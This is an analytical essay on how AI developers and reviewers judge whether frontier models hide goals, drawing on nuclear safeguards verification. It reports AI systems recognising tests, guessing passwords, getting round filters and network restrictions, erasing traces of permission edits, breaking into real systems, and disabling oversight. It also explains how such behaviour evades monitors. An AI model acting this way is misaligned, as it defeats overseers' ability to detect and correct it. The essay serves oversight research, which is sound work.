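In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, an outside research organisation that tests AI models, agreed with the grade but was less convinced by the evidence about goals. A model that fails at elaborate deception might still manage to keep quiet about an aim, since that is not a complex task, and training could even have taught it to. Anthropic had penalised Opus 4 when it caught the model cheating on training tasks, and a model might respond by cheating only where it could avoid being caught. METR also thought that finding planted goals proved little about subtler misalignment, because the planted behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger.

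METR could accept the grade despite these doubts because Opus 4 was not very capable. For a more capable model, the same grade would have to rest mostly on evidence about the model's goals, and METR found that part of the case weaker. Anthropic expected this problem and wrote that models in the relatively near future might be able to subvert many of its tests and safeguards.

### One grade, several levels

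Later grades come from Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 and from the system cards that the company publishes with each new model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 both grade the risk "very low" and then qualify that grade.

| Date | Model | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
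| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |

"Very low" in July 2026 therefore meant more risk than "very low" in October 2025. The definition had also changed slightly, with "significantly harmful outcomes" that misaligned actions substantially enable replacing contributions to catastrophe. Neither the 2025 report nor the Opus 5 card attaches a probability to the words. "Low" is presumably worse than "very low", so readers can rank the grades for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, but they cannot tell how much the grades differ or whether the assessors had changed how they used the terms.

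A model can get a worse risk grade without behaving worse. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The company compared it to a skilled mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads climbers to more dangerous places. Considering a model's goals and abilities together is a sensible way to estimate harm, but the combined grade doesn't show how likely Anthropic thinks a hidden goal is.

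The grade for Opus 5 depends heavily on comparison with Claude Fable 5, whose risk Anthropic had already graded "very low". Anthropic judged Opus 5 no more capable overall and no worse aligned. The Fable 5 assessment was itself an update of the one for Mythos Preview. Building on earlier assessments saves work and is reasonable if they were right, but an error in the Mythos Preview assessment would carry over to the later ones.

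Anthropic collected new evidence about Opus 5. The model was better than some recent ones at carrying out a harmful task unnoticed, though not as good as Mythos Preview. While staff were using it, it occasionally tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions. An intermediate version that had been logged out of a service guessed common passwords to get back in. Such attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions that Anthropic monitored, which could still mean up to a thousand in ten million. Anthropic judged that the model made these attempts to finish the user's task, and found no sandbagging or long-term strategic deception in its monitoring.

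### From a grade to an argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, sets out its reasoning in eight main claims. It separates misalignment that the company knows about from misalignment it might have missed, and misalignment that is pervasive from misalignment that depends on context. A lasting hidden goal would come closest to what the report calls "unknown severe pervasive misalignment". It considers this "very unlikely" and gives four supporting claims, each of them weaker:

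- Experience with earlier models makes it unlikely.
- Experiments in which researchers deliberately tried to train misaligned models make it somewhat unlikely.
- The particular training these models received is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

Several modest pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they do not share a weakness. Suppose the chance of such misalignment starts at 20 per cent, or odds of 1:4, and each of four lines of evidence halves the odds. If the four are independent, the odds fall to 1:64, a chance of about 1.5 per cent. If all four depend on the same mistaken assumption about what tests can reveal, together they halve the odds at most once, which leaves a chance of at least 11 per cent. Experience with earlier models and the latest assessment could easily share such an assumption, because testers know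 the earlier models largely through similar tests.

A document like this resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers writing one have to state what each conclusion depends on, so critics can challenge one step at a time. The August report also lists ways it could be wrong. The models might be better at concealment, or recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. Their tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, and harmful behaviour might appear only in circumstances nobody has tried.

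OpenAI has tied such arguments more directly to decisions. In September 2026 it proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs could continue, and it decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model after alignment tests. That decision is fairly good evidence that the tests can produce results the company does not want, which readers could not tell from good grades alone.

The quality of a safety case also depends on whether staff feel free to report bad results. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and said that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". The blogger thezvi quotes him in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* as arguing that attention to specific rules and laws is not enough without a change of culture. His criticism does not show that any particular report was wrong, but few people were better placed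 to see how OpenAI produced its reports.

### What outside reviewers could check

For its 2025 review, METR received the full report without redactions, sample data from alignment tests and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. It also gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had not penalised the model for reasoning openly about misbehaviour. Such penalties might teach a model to keep these thoughts out of its written reasoning. Anthropic first replied that the amount of such training had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

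The correction is the best evidence in the series that outside review improves these findings. It also shows how much the reviewers depended on the company, which had to find the error in its own records and admit it. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into each model. It had hoped to compare the company's answers with what employees said in private, but had interviewed only one employee by publication.

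METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR says that it saw five passages withheld from the public and that Anthropic responded to more than two dozen questions.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the companies with much wider access. The review that METR published on 20 October does not show what the pledge will achieve, because METR had agreed to conduct it before Anthropic announced its new terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. METR therefore examined the case for much more capable models less closely than it had examined Opus 4 a year earlier.

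Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, a power no state has over an IAEA conclusion. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says its own conclusions did not change during the publication review. Even so, a veto makes favourable reviews less informative, because readers would never see an unfavourable one that the company had blocked.

The Opus 5 card and the August report each include a review by Claude itself. A model with a hidden goal would have reason to approve a report that missed that goal, so Claude's approval is very weak evidence, though a specific objection could be useful.

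### Models that recognise a test

A model with a hidden goal would do best to behave well whenever it was tested. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can therefore undermine any finding that relies on good behaviour in tests. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, reported in September 2025 that signs of this awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental training run. Anthropic noticed warning signs in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 while METR was still reviewing the Opus 4 report, which covered neither model.

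A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose an audit catches a hidden goal 60 per cent of the time if the model does not recognise it as a test, and never if the model does. If the model recognises a share *e* of audits, the chance of detection is

0.6 × (1 − *e*).

| Audits the model recognises | Chance of detection | Chance of a hidden goal after a clean audit, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
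| 2% | 59% | 4.4% |
| 20.6% | 48% | 5.5% |
| 90% | 6% | 9.5% |

At the rates Apollo Research and OpenAI measured, the loss is modest. But those rates may be too low, because testers can easily count only the cases in which a model shows signs of recognising a test. METR suspected that Opus 4 could learn to recognise evaluations without needing to reason about it. The calculation also treats an audit as one event, although a real audit includes many conversations. A model that recognised a random fifth of them would have trouble hiding a dangerous goal. Hiding it would be much easier if that fifth included every conversation that offered a good chance to act on the goal, and those may be the hardest for testers to make realistic.

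Anthropic tried to deal with this for Opus 5 by building tests from real work sessions, with the company's own code, and choosing sessions that gave the model especially good opportunities to undermine the company. It still found elevated evaluation awareness, though less than in some other recent models, and concluded that this was unlikely to have significantly weakened its assessment. Realistic tests are the right remedy, but Anthropic's conclusion is still a judgement, because the model may have recognised the tests without showing it.

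### How far written reasoning can be trusted

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other AI models to scan it for signs of misbehaviour. Much of the case for Opus 4 depended on this monitoring. Anthropic argued that the model could not devise a complicated deception without writing some of it down, where a monitor would detect it.

The argument is weaker for simple deceptions. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers slipped models a hint about the right answer to a question. The models often switched to the hinted answer, but mentioned the hint in only 20 to 30 per cent of those cases. This shows that a monitor can read all the reasoning and still miss what determined the answer. The omissions do not establish that the models were hiding anything, since people also leave out influences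 they have not noticed.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative, which is why METR had asked whether Anthropic penalised Opus 4 for reasoning openly about misbehaviour. Anthropic said it had moved away from this kind of training pressure in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, partly to be able to rely more on their written reasoning. OpenAI, however, found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become less reliable for monitoring.

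Developers can then look for evidence inside the model. Transformer describes a case in which Mythos Preview inserted code that gave it permission to edit a file, then removed the traces and called this tidying up. A tool that translates a model's internal activity into words described the same step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic says such behaviour was extremely rare, and the known cases seem to come from early versions of the model. The tool could have been wrong, as activation tools sometimes are in blind audits, but its description fitted what the model had done.

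### Incidents outside planned tests

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems three times during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. These incidents complicate the usual worry about evaluation awareness, because a model that wrongly believes it is in a test may do real damage.

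The company had found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while gathering material for METR. The missed transcripts included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. This evidence existed when Anthropic graded the finished model in February, but nobody had found it. The reliability of a statement that monitoring surfaced nothing worse therefore depends on how thorough the search was. Finding the fourth incident earlier might not have changed the grade, since the company says it had described both faults in earlier system cards.

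Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Four incidents are too few to measure precisely what share the scan catches, because a search that caught only 40 per cent of such incidents would still find all four about once in 40 attempts. The test was also easier because the staff who designed the scan already knew what the four incidents involved.

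In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, which the company considered much less severe. For example, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, and readers can learn of incidents like these between reports.

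Evidence from ordinary users is less controlled but does not depend on a developer's decision to disclose it. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) identified 698 scheming-related incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in 183,420 transcripts posted on X. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest probably does not explain the whole increase. Wider use of AI agents might explain much of the rest.

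Not all of the 698 incidents show a hidden goal, because the researchers also counted behaviour that might be a precursor to scheming, such as a model openly disregarding an instruction. They found no catastrophic case. The total could also be far too low, because people post only what they notice, and they would not notice a model that schemed successfully.

### Reading too much into the evidence

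Evaluators can also see scheming where there is none. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and her trainers took this as a new phrase. Enthusiasm collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

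Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in work on AI: striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, no clear account of what would count as scheming, and language that assumes models have human motives. In one well-known experiment, researchers told models to achieve their goal "at all costs" and then gave them a chance to disable an oversight mechanism. Some did, but they may only have been following a forceful instruction. The critics say the evidence is too weak for strong claims either way, and they do not dismiss the risk.

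Their criticism matters for any finding about a particular model, as the false accusations in the Institute's own sandbagging game showed. An evaluator who treats every odd transcript as evidence of scheming will raise many false alarms, and developers may start to ignore alarms.

Other researchers have answered parts of the criticism. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that many experiments are artificial and respond with examples from real use. These help to show that such behaviour happens outside the laboratory, but without a control condition they cannot show why. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) add controls in *SchemeArena*, using 400 scenarios in which they could separately vary the model's long-term goal, the pressure on it, the hints it received and how closely someone watched it. Giving the model an explicit long-term goal increased scheming the most, which supports the suspicion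 that instructions produced much of the behaviour in earlier experiments. But the models sometimes schemed without a goal, hints or pressure, so instructions cannot explain all of it. The results do not show how common scheming is in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed.

The same standard should apply when a developer interprets behaviour as harmless. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 guessed passwords to complete a task. That is the most natural reading, but one transcript cannot rule out another motive. Testers could repeat the situation once with a legitimate way to log in, and once with no task left to complete after logging in. If the model stopped guessing passwords in both cases, Anthropic's explanation would be much more convincing. If it kept guessing, testers would have a reason to look for another motive.

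## Proposals to reuse IAEA methods for AI

People who call for an "IAEA for AI" usually want an inspectorate that could tell whether a state or company was secretly training a powerful model. Finding a hidden goal is a different problem. Even if a government declared every data centre on its territory and a company honestly reported every training run, the resulting model could still have a goal that neither knew about.

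### Hidden activity and hidden goals

Verification proposals generally address concealment by the party under inspection, such as a state hiding a data centre. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) focuses on detecting unauthorised AI development, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that well-resourced governments will try to defeat the checks.

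When a model hides a goal, the object under inspection is doing the concealing, and it may deceive its developer as well as the inspectors. South Korea is a partial parallel, because its government said it had not known about its scientists' nuclear experiments. But the scientists knew, and inspectors could interview them, whereas there may be nobody who knows about a model's hidden goal. Unlike uranium, a model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

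| | Hidden activity | Hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what conceals it | A state or company | The model, perhaps without its developer's knowledge |
| What inspectors look for | Undeclared chips, data centres or training runs | An aim the model does not reveal in tests |
| Useful evidence | Chip inventories, power use, satellite images, employees' accounts | Behaviour in tests, training data, activations |

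An international body with exclusive rights to frontier AI would need to know whether anyone else was training a frontier model in secret, and whether its own models had hidden goals. Inspecting other people's data centres would help only with the first question.

### Which IAEA tools might transfer

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looks for an AI equivalent of each. It considers how complex each equivalent would be to build, whether it would require international cooperation, who would want it and how soon it could start. It discusses three of them in detail.

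| IAEA tool | Possible AI version | Feasibility, according to Krawec |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System, a database of public information | A public database of model releases, research, patents, leaks and chip shipments | High: researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme, for information beyond a state's legal duties | Developers publish more about incidents, outside audits and attempts to make their models misbehave | Medium: developers already publish system cards, but would have to agree to add more |
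| Physical Inventory Listing, an itemised list of a facility's nuclear material | A confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low: a central authority would need the power to demand it |

The IAEA's database collects new items twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Analysts then spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding them. An AI version would be cheap, but Krawec accepts that its coverage would be incomplete. Incidents like those users posted on X could give auditors leads about hidden goals, but the AI database would not include a goal that no user had noticed.

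Her ratings measure how easily someone could introduce a tool, not how much it would detect. The hardware list has the lowest rating of the three, but it may be the most useful for catching a violation because it would give inspectors something to sample from. Suppose a data centre declares 100,000 chips and its operator has secretly moved 5,000 elsewhere. If inspectors can recognise a missing or substituted chip, a random sample of 45 has a 90 per cent chance of including at least one. That is almost the same as the 44 containers they would have to measure in the plutonium store, although this inventory is a thousand times larger. In a large inventory, the sample size depends mainly on the share missing. But sampling would not find chips that were never on the list, or show what the listed chips had computed.

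Krawec also recommends that AI inspectors copy the IAEA's practice of comparing three streams of information, which for AI would be public sources, voluntary disclosures, and third-party work such as inspections and measurements of computing use. This should work well for detecting hidden activity, because a shipping record, a company's declaration and an inspector's count come from different people, and a violator would have to falsify all three consistently. It would work less well for detecting hidden goals, because a system card, a user's post and an outside audit may all depend on the behaviour of the same model, which could mislead everyone in the same way.

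### Verifying computing power

The most detailed plan for detecting hidden activity comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They started from an IAEA framework and adapted it to work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to establish four things:

- The developer really did the training or other work it declared.
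- The declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require, such as acceptable results in a safety test.
- Nobody used the declared chips for undeclared work.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large number of undeclared chips spread over many places.

A violator has to defeat only one of these checks and will presumably choose the weakest. If three of them would each catch a violation 90 per cent of the time and the fourth only 20 per cent, the overall chance of detection is about 20 per cent, and strengthening the first three would barely raise it.

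Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways of carrying out the checks, three of them technical. Security features inside the chips could record what the chips do, and separate devices could intercept data passing between them. Sensors could also measure quantities such as power use, from which inspectors would estimate how much computing had taken place. The inspectors could then rerun parts of the declared work to see whether it gave the same results and accounted for all the estimated computing.

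The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Governments could introduce these soonest, because they require no new hardware and many people work on a frontier model. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254. As AI systems take over more of the engineering, fewer people will be able to report a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers might have to train automated engineers to report violations. That could help against a dishonest company, but it would be a poor safeguard if the automated engineers had a hidden goal that the violation served.

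They expect violators to be able to get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. States would have to install purpose-built verification devices in data centres and set up a separate data centre, checked by all sides, to analyse the results confidentially. The estimate is more credible because it assumes unfavourable conditions, including that developers can split training among distant sites with little loss of efficiency. But governments would still have to pay for the equipment and let rivals install it.

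Hidden data centres could remain the weakest point, as secret plants are for the IAEA. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), an earlier study by the same lead author, reports that the agency has no comprehensive process of its own for finding undeclared facilities and relies heavily on tips from intelligence agencies. Baker knows of no major failure where a state had both a CSA and an AP. But he calls APs "nearly untested" against secret weapons work, so the lack of known major failures is weak evidence that they would detect it.

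### How far the proposals reach hidden goals

None of these proposals appears to include a procedure for certifying that a model has no hidden goal. Baker and colleagues come closest, because the second of their four checks could cover a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. Inspectors could confirm that a developer had run a required test on the right model and reported the result honestly. Baker and colleagues do not address whether the test could detect a hidden goal, and they describe improving such tests as an unsolved problem. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging among the open-ended challenges of evaluating models.

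Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would certify how well states regulate frontier AI. States without a certificate could not import advanced chips, which would give governments a strong reason to cooperate. But the agency would certify a state's regulations, and even regulations that required every known test could miss a hidden goal.

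Verifying computing power could nevertheless make alignment audits more reliable. METR had to rely on Anthropic's account of how it trained Claude Opus 4. If trusted devices had recorded logs during training, METR could have checked that account. Auditors who search training data for the source of a hidden goal would also benefit from proof that the data was complete and that the model they examined was the one people would use.

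However, the same proposals limit what inspectors can see, to protect trade and state secrets. Baker and colleagues describe one arrangement in which an inspector's program could run the model without free access to its weights, and might return only a pass or a fail. That result is enough for a fixed test, but an alignment audit is open-ended, and auditors may need to read individual transcripts, as the researcher who identified Anthropic's saboteurs did.

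Baker and colleagues say that people or AI agents might investigate more freely inside a secure system, but that people make confidentiality harder to protect. Using AI agents would reduce that problem, but inspectors would first need good reason to believe that the agents themselves had no hidden goals.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Uranium and plutonium are scarce and leave physical traces, whereas a trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy. Krawec says critics often dismiss an "IAEA for AI" because of such differences in technology, as well as differences in enforcement and the role of states. She replies that they are usually thinking of the whole organisation, and that some of the IAEA's tools do not depend on measuring nuclear material.

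At least for large training runs, inspectors can track chips instead of software. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each controlled nuclear item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) adds that reasoning models can gain new abilities by computing for longer when someone uses them, with no new training run to detect. Belfield accepts that his plan would be much less compelling if progress stopped depending on large amounts of computing. Tracking chips also cannot reveal a hidden goal in a model that a developer trained openly.

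Another objection is that the IAEA can inspect only because states agreed to let it. Krawec gives hardware lists a low rating because no comparable authority exists for AI. Baker replies that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors began with research reactors before they covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. He recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI, with legal powers that states can extend when they have the political will. He also wants researchers to develop affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets. Inspectors under New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, did something similar when they counted the warheads on a missile through soft covers that hid their design.

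The history also shows that a weak first system can last a long time. Baker reports that the negotiators of the original safeguards agreements had expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants. The AP was the remedy after Iraq proved them wrong, but more than 30 states with a CSA still lacked one in 2025. If the founders of an AI inspectorate did not give it the power to look for hidden goals, later governments might find it just as hard to add that power.

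Better verification can also help states reach an agreement. Harack and colleagues note that governments concluded the Chemical Weapons Convention only after solving the problem of verifying it, which took decades. That is a good reason to begin the technical work before there is a treaty. But verification can only remove an obstacle to agreement. If a government expects a lead in AI to give it a lasting advantage, reliable inspection will not by itself persuade it to give up that lead.

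Even a credible finding does not determine how states will respond. The response to Iran's non-compliance, for example, was slow and divided. Baker suggests that an international finding still matters because other countries may not believe an accusation from one government's intelligence service. Such a finding can make a collective response possible but does not guarantee one.

Slow responses could do more harm with AI than with nuclear material. Daley argues that a system which detects a forbidden training run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Inspectors who recover a stolen cylinder of uranium hexafluoride have taken that material back from the thief, but recovering one copy of a model does not remove the others. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training and consequences that the parties agree on in advance. An examiner's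 finding about a hidden goal would likewise be most useful before anybody outside the developer had a copy of the model.

### How much verification is enough

Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that technical evidence cannot settle how much verification is adequate. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were necessary because seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

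A simple calculation shows why experts could not have chosen between three inspections and seven. Suppose seismologists recorded 50 ambiguous events in a year, one of which was a secret test, and inspectors picked events at random. Three inspections would have a 6 per cent chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 14 per cent chance. Whether either chance is acceptable depends on how much harm one secret test would do, how strongly the risk of exposure would deter it, and what unrelated military secrets inspectors might learn.

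Daley applies this to a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would each declare large training runs in advance and let the other side monitor them. To confirm the size of a run, monitors might ask how many chips it uses, how they are connected, and how much network traffic there is. The answers could also reveal how fast a country can assemble computing power and which sites do national-security work. This risk would grow as analysis improves, because a government could store today's monitoring data and learn more from it later.

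He describes a cycle that could follow. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspection, which increases the fear of spying. Opponents can base these demands on real possibilities. In the test-ban debate, they pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. How practical this was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each side preferred the assumptions that suited it.

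Making an international body the only frontier developer might avoid some of this rivalry, but auditors looking for hidden goals would still need the body's most sensitive information. Training data, code and weights are among the most useful evidence for such an audit, but a thief could use them to copy or rebuild the model. Governments would therefore have to decide how much risk of theft to accept for a better chance of finding a hidden goal.

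Daley expects his proposals to slow the cycle but not end it. He proposes letting the inspected side check what monitors collected and kept, and having experts trusted by both sides test possible ways to cheat and publish how uncertain their results are. He also wants joint trials of monitoring methods before governments settle their positions. Such trials helped prepare the verification system of a later test-ban treaty, but they took two decades, and he says AI would need much shorter cycles. The aim is to detect serious cheating early enough to respond; he writes that "We will not prove the negative". Joint trials would give governments a measured detection rate, though they could still disagree about whether it was high enough.

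## What a graded finding on hidden AI goals would need

A finding about hidden goals would need a measured detection rate and rules on access, wording and renewal. The cases so far provide most of the material for these rules. In the table, "clean finding" means the broader conclusion for a state, the IAEA's older annual statement for Iraq, or a good audit result or risk grade for a model.

| Case | What was declared | What could be hidden | Evaluators' access | Trace of concealment | How detection was measured | What ended, delayed or prevented a clean finding |
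|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | Reactor fuel, mainly at Tuwaitha | Enrichment and weapons work | Agreed points in declared facilities | Equipment, buildings, documents | For declared material only | Searches after the Gulf War |
| North Korea | One reprocessing run | Further runs and their plutonium | Declared sites; no sampling at two suspected waste stores | Isotopes that did not match | Not measured | Mismatched samples, then refusal |
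| South Africa | All nuclear material, after it dismantled its weapons | Part of the highly enriched uranium | Any facility they asked for; production records | A gap in the uranium balance | Error range of the balance | Long checks; first drawn for 2010 |
| South Korea | Material at declared facilities | Small enrichment and plutonium experiments | Declared sites; wider access from 2004 | Particles in hot cells | Not measured | Checks on the experiments |
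| Japan | A large civilian fuel cycle | A secret reprocessing plant, for example | Declared sites and complementary access | Purchases, releases, missing fuel | For declared material only | Nothing, even with fuel out of reach at Fukushima |
| Iran | Enriched uranium and the plants that handle it | Old undeclared material; uranium moved since June 2025 | Wider access until 2021; very little since June 2025 | Man-made uranium particles | For declared material, until access stopped | Unexplained particles, then lost access |
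| Ukraine | Civilian nuclear material | Changes at sites inspectors cannot reach | Most of the programme | Missing material, if inspectors return | For the sites they can reach | Loss of access in wartime |
| Models with planted goals | In some trials, the training data | A goal or habit that researchers planted | Conversation; sometimes data and weights | Odd answers, revealing data, activations | By counting against known answers | Not applicable: each audit covers one model |
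| Developers' risk grades | The developer's account of training and tests | A goal nobody intended | Full for the developer, partial for reviewers | Behaviour, written reasoning, activations | Partly, with planted goals | Each new model needs a new grade |

Researchers who plant goals in AI models have measured how often examiners find the hidden goal itself, and no one has a comparable measurement for nuclear inspections. But nuclear inspectors have better traces to look for. Any competent laboratory could identify the particles from Seoul, whereas researchers do not yet know which patterns in a model's weights would reliably reveal a goal that arose by accident.

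### What repeated clean findings are worth

How much reassurance a long run of broader conclusions adds to a single one depends on whether each year's search could have found something that earlier searches missed.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Let *p*, the chance that a state or a model hides a danger, start at 10 per cent. Let *d*, the chance that one year's search finds the danger if it exists, be 30 per cent. Assume that the searches are independent and raise no false alarms. After *n* clean years, the chance that the danger exists is

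*p*(1 − *d*)^*n* / [*p*(1 − *d*)^*n* + (1 − *p*)].

Five clean years bring it down to about 1.8 per cent.

Now suppose that the method cannot find some dangers at all, however often anyone applies it. Let *h* be the share of hidden dangers that are invisible in this way. The chance that a danger survives *n* searches is then

*s* = *h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *d*)^*n*,

and the chance that it exists after *n* clean years is

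*ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)].

If *h* is one half, the result after five clean years is about 6.1 per cent. With more clean years, *s* shrinks towards *h* and the result falls towards, but never below, *ph* / [*ph* + (1 − *p*)], which is about 5.3 per cent.

| Clean years | All dangers visible, 30% found each year | Half invisible, 30% of the rest found each year | Half invisible, 60% of the rest found each year |
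|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2% | 8.6% | 7.2% |
| 2 | 5.2% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 5.4% | 5.3% |

Suppose one method finds 30 per cent of all remaining dangers each year, while another finds 60 per cent of those in one half and never finds any in the other half. Both give the same result after one year, but after five years the remaining risk is about three times higher with the second method. The detection rate from a single round of testing therefore does not show how much further rounds would help. Researchers can check this by planting goals in models, repeating an audit on the same models and counting what the later rounds add. AuditBench gives some reason for pessimism, since its agent found certain behaviours almost every time and others hardly ever.

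For a concealed nuclear plant, *h* depends on where inspectors may go. It was close to 1 for Iraq's separate enrichment programme, so fifteen clean years would have been little better evidence than one. Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan raises the same problem, because clean visits to the Bushehr power station would not reduce the risk at Isfahan, however many there were.

But the share of nuclear work that inspectors can't see can shrink over time. A plant needs staff and supplies for as long as it runs, so an engineer may defect or a supplier's government may report an export. Inspectors also gain new methods, as they did when they began taking samples in hot cells.

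Auditors may not have this advantage with a model that recognises tests. Its weights stay the same until someone retrains it, so if it recognises every dangerous test this year, it will recognise the same tests next year. However, auditors could run the equivalent of ten annual searches in a week, which would bring them almost to the 5.3 per cent floor.

After that they would need a different kind of evidence. If a search of the training data would expose half of the goals that behavioural tests cannot, the invisible share would fall to a quarter and the floor to 2.7 per cent. Training data is promising because a model cannot hide what is in it by behaving well, although an earlier model that helped write the data might have hidden something there.

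### A finding on the IAEA's pattern

The finding described below is hypothetical. No government or company uses it, and its thresholds are placeholders that would need testing. It is meant to let assessors conclude as much about a model as the evidence supports, in wording that makes clear how good the evidence was.

Before examiners could issue the best grade, they would need:

- the exact weights, with a digital fingerprint (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file), so that anyone can check which model the finding covers;
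- the training data and code, with records from trusted devices to show that nothing is missing;
- versions of the model that the developer saved earlier in training;
- permission to train copies, which the blue team in the sandbagging game had only in its second phase;
- logs of the model's use, including tests that went wrong.

The developer would have to accept these terms before training began and should not be able to abandon them partway through, as Iran did with the Additional Protocol.

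The examiners would also have to test themselves on copies of the model, some with planted goals and some without. For tests of ways to cheat on a computing agreement, Daley recommends threat models agreed in advance, independent replication and confidence intervals. All three would suit these trials. If the examiners found fewer than, say, half of the planted goals, they could not issue a clean finding, even if they had seen everything they asked for.

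The examiners would still have to decide how much work is enough. The IAEA sets a sufficient level of activity for each state. Engineers who build car electronics or aircraft software can look up how much assurance work a given level of risk requires. Frontier AI has no such standard, according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), so the examiners would have to write one.

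Four grades would cover the possible outcomes.

| Grade | Exact wording | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No indication | "We completed all required evaluations of the weights identified here, explained every anomaly, and found no indication of a hidden goal. In blind trials on copies of this model, the same evaluations found [x] per cent of planted goals and wrongly flagged [y] per cent of innocent copies." | Release with monitoring; the model may help to train successors, which need their own findings |
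| Evaluation continuing | "We have found no indication of a hidden goal so far. The following evaluations and anomalies remain open: [list]." | Use only inside the developer, with checks on its output; no part in training other models |
| No finding | "We lacked the access or the tested methods to say whether this model has a hidden goal." | Isolated testing only |
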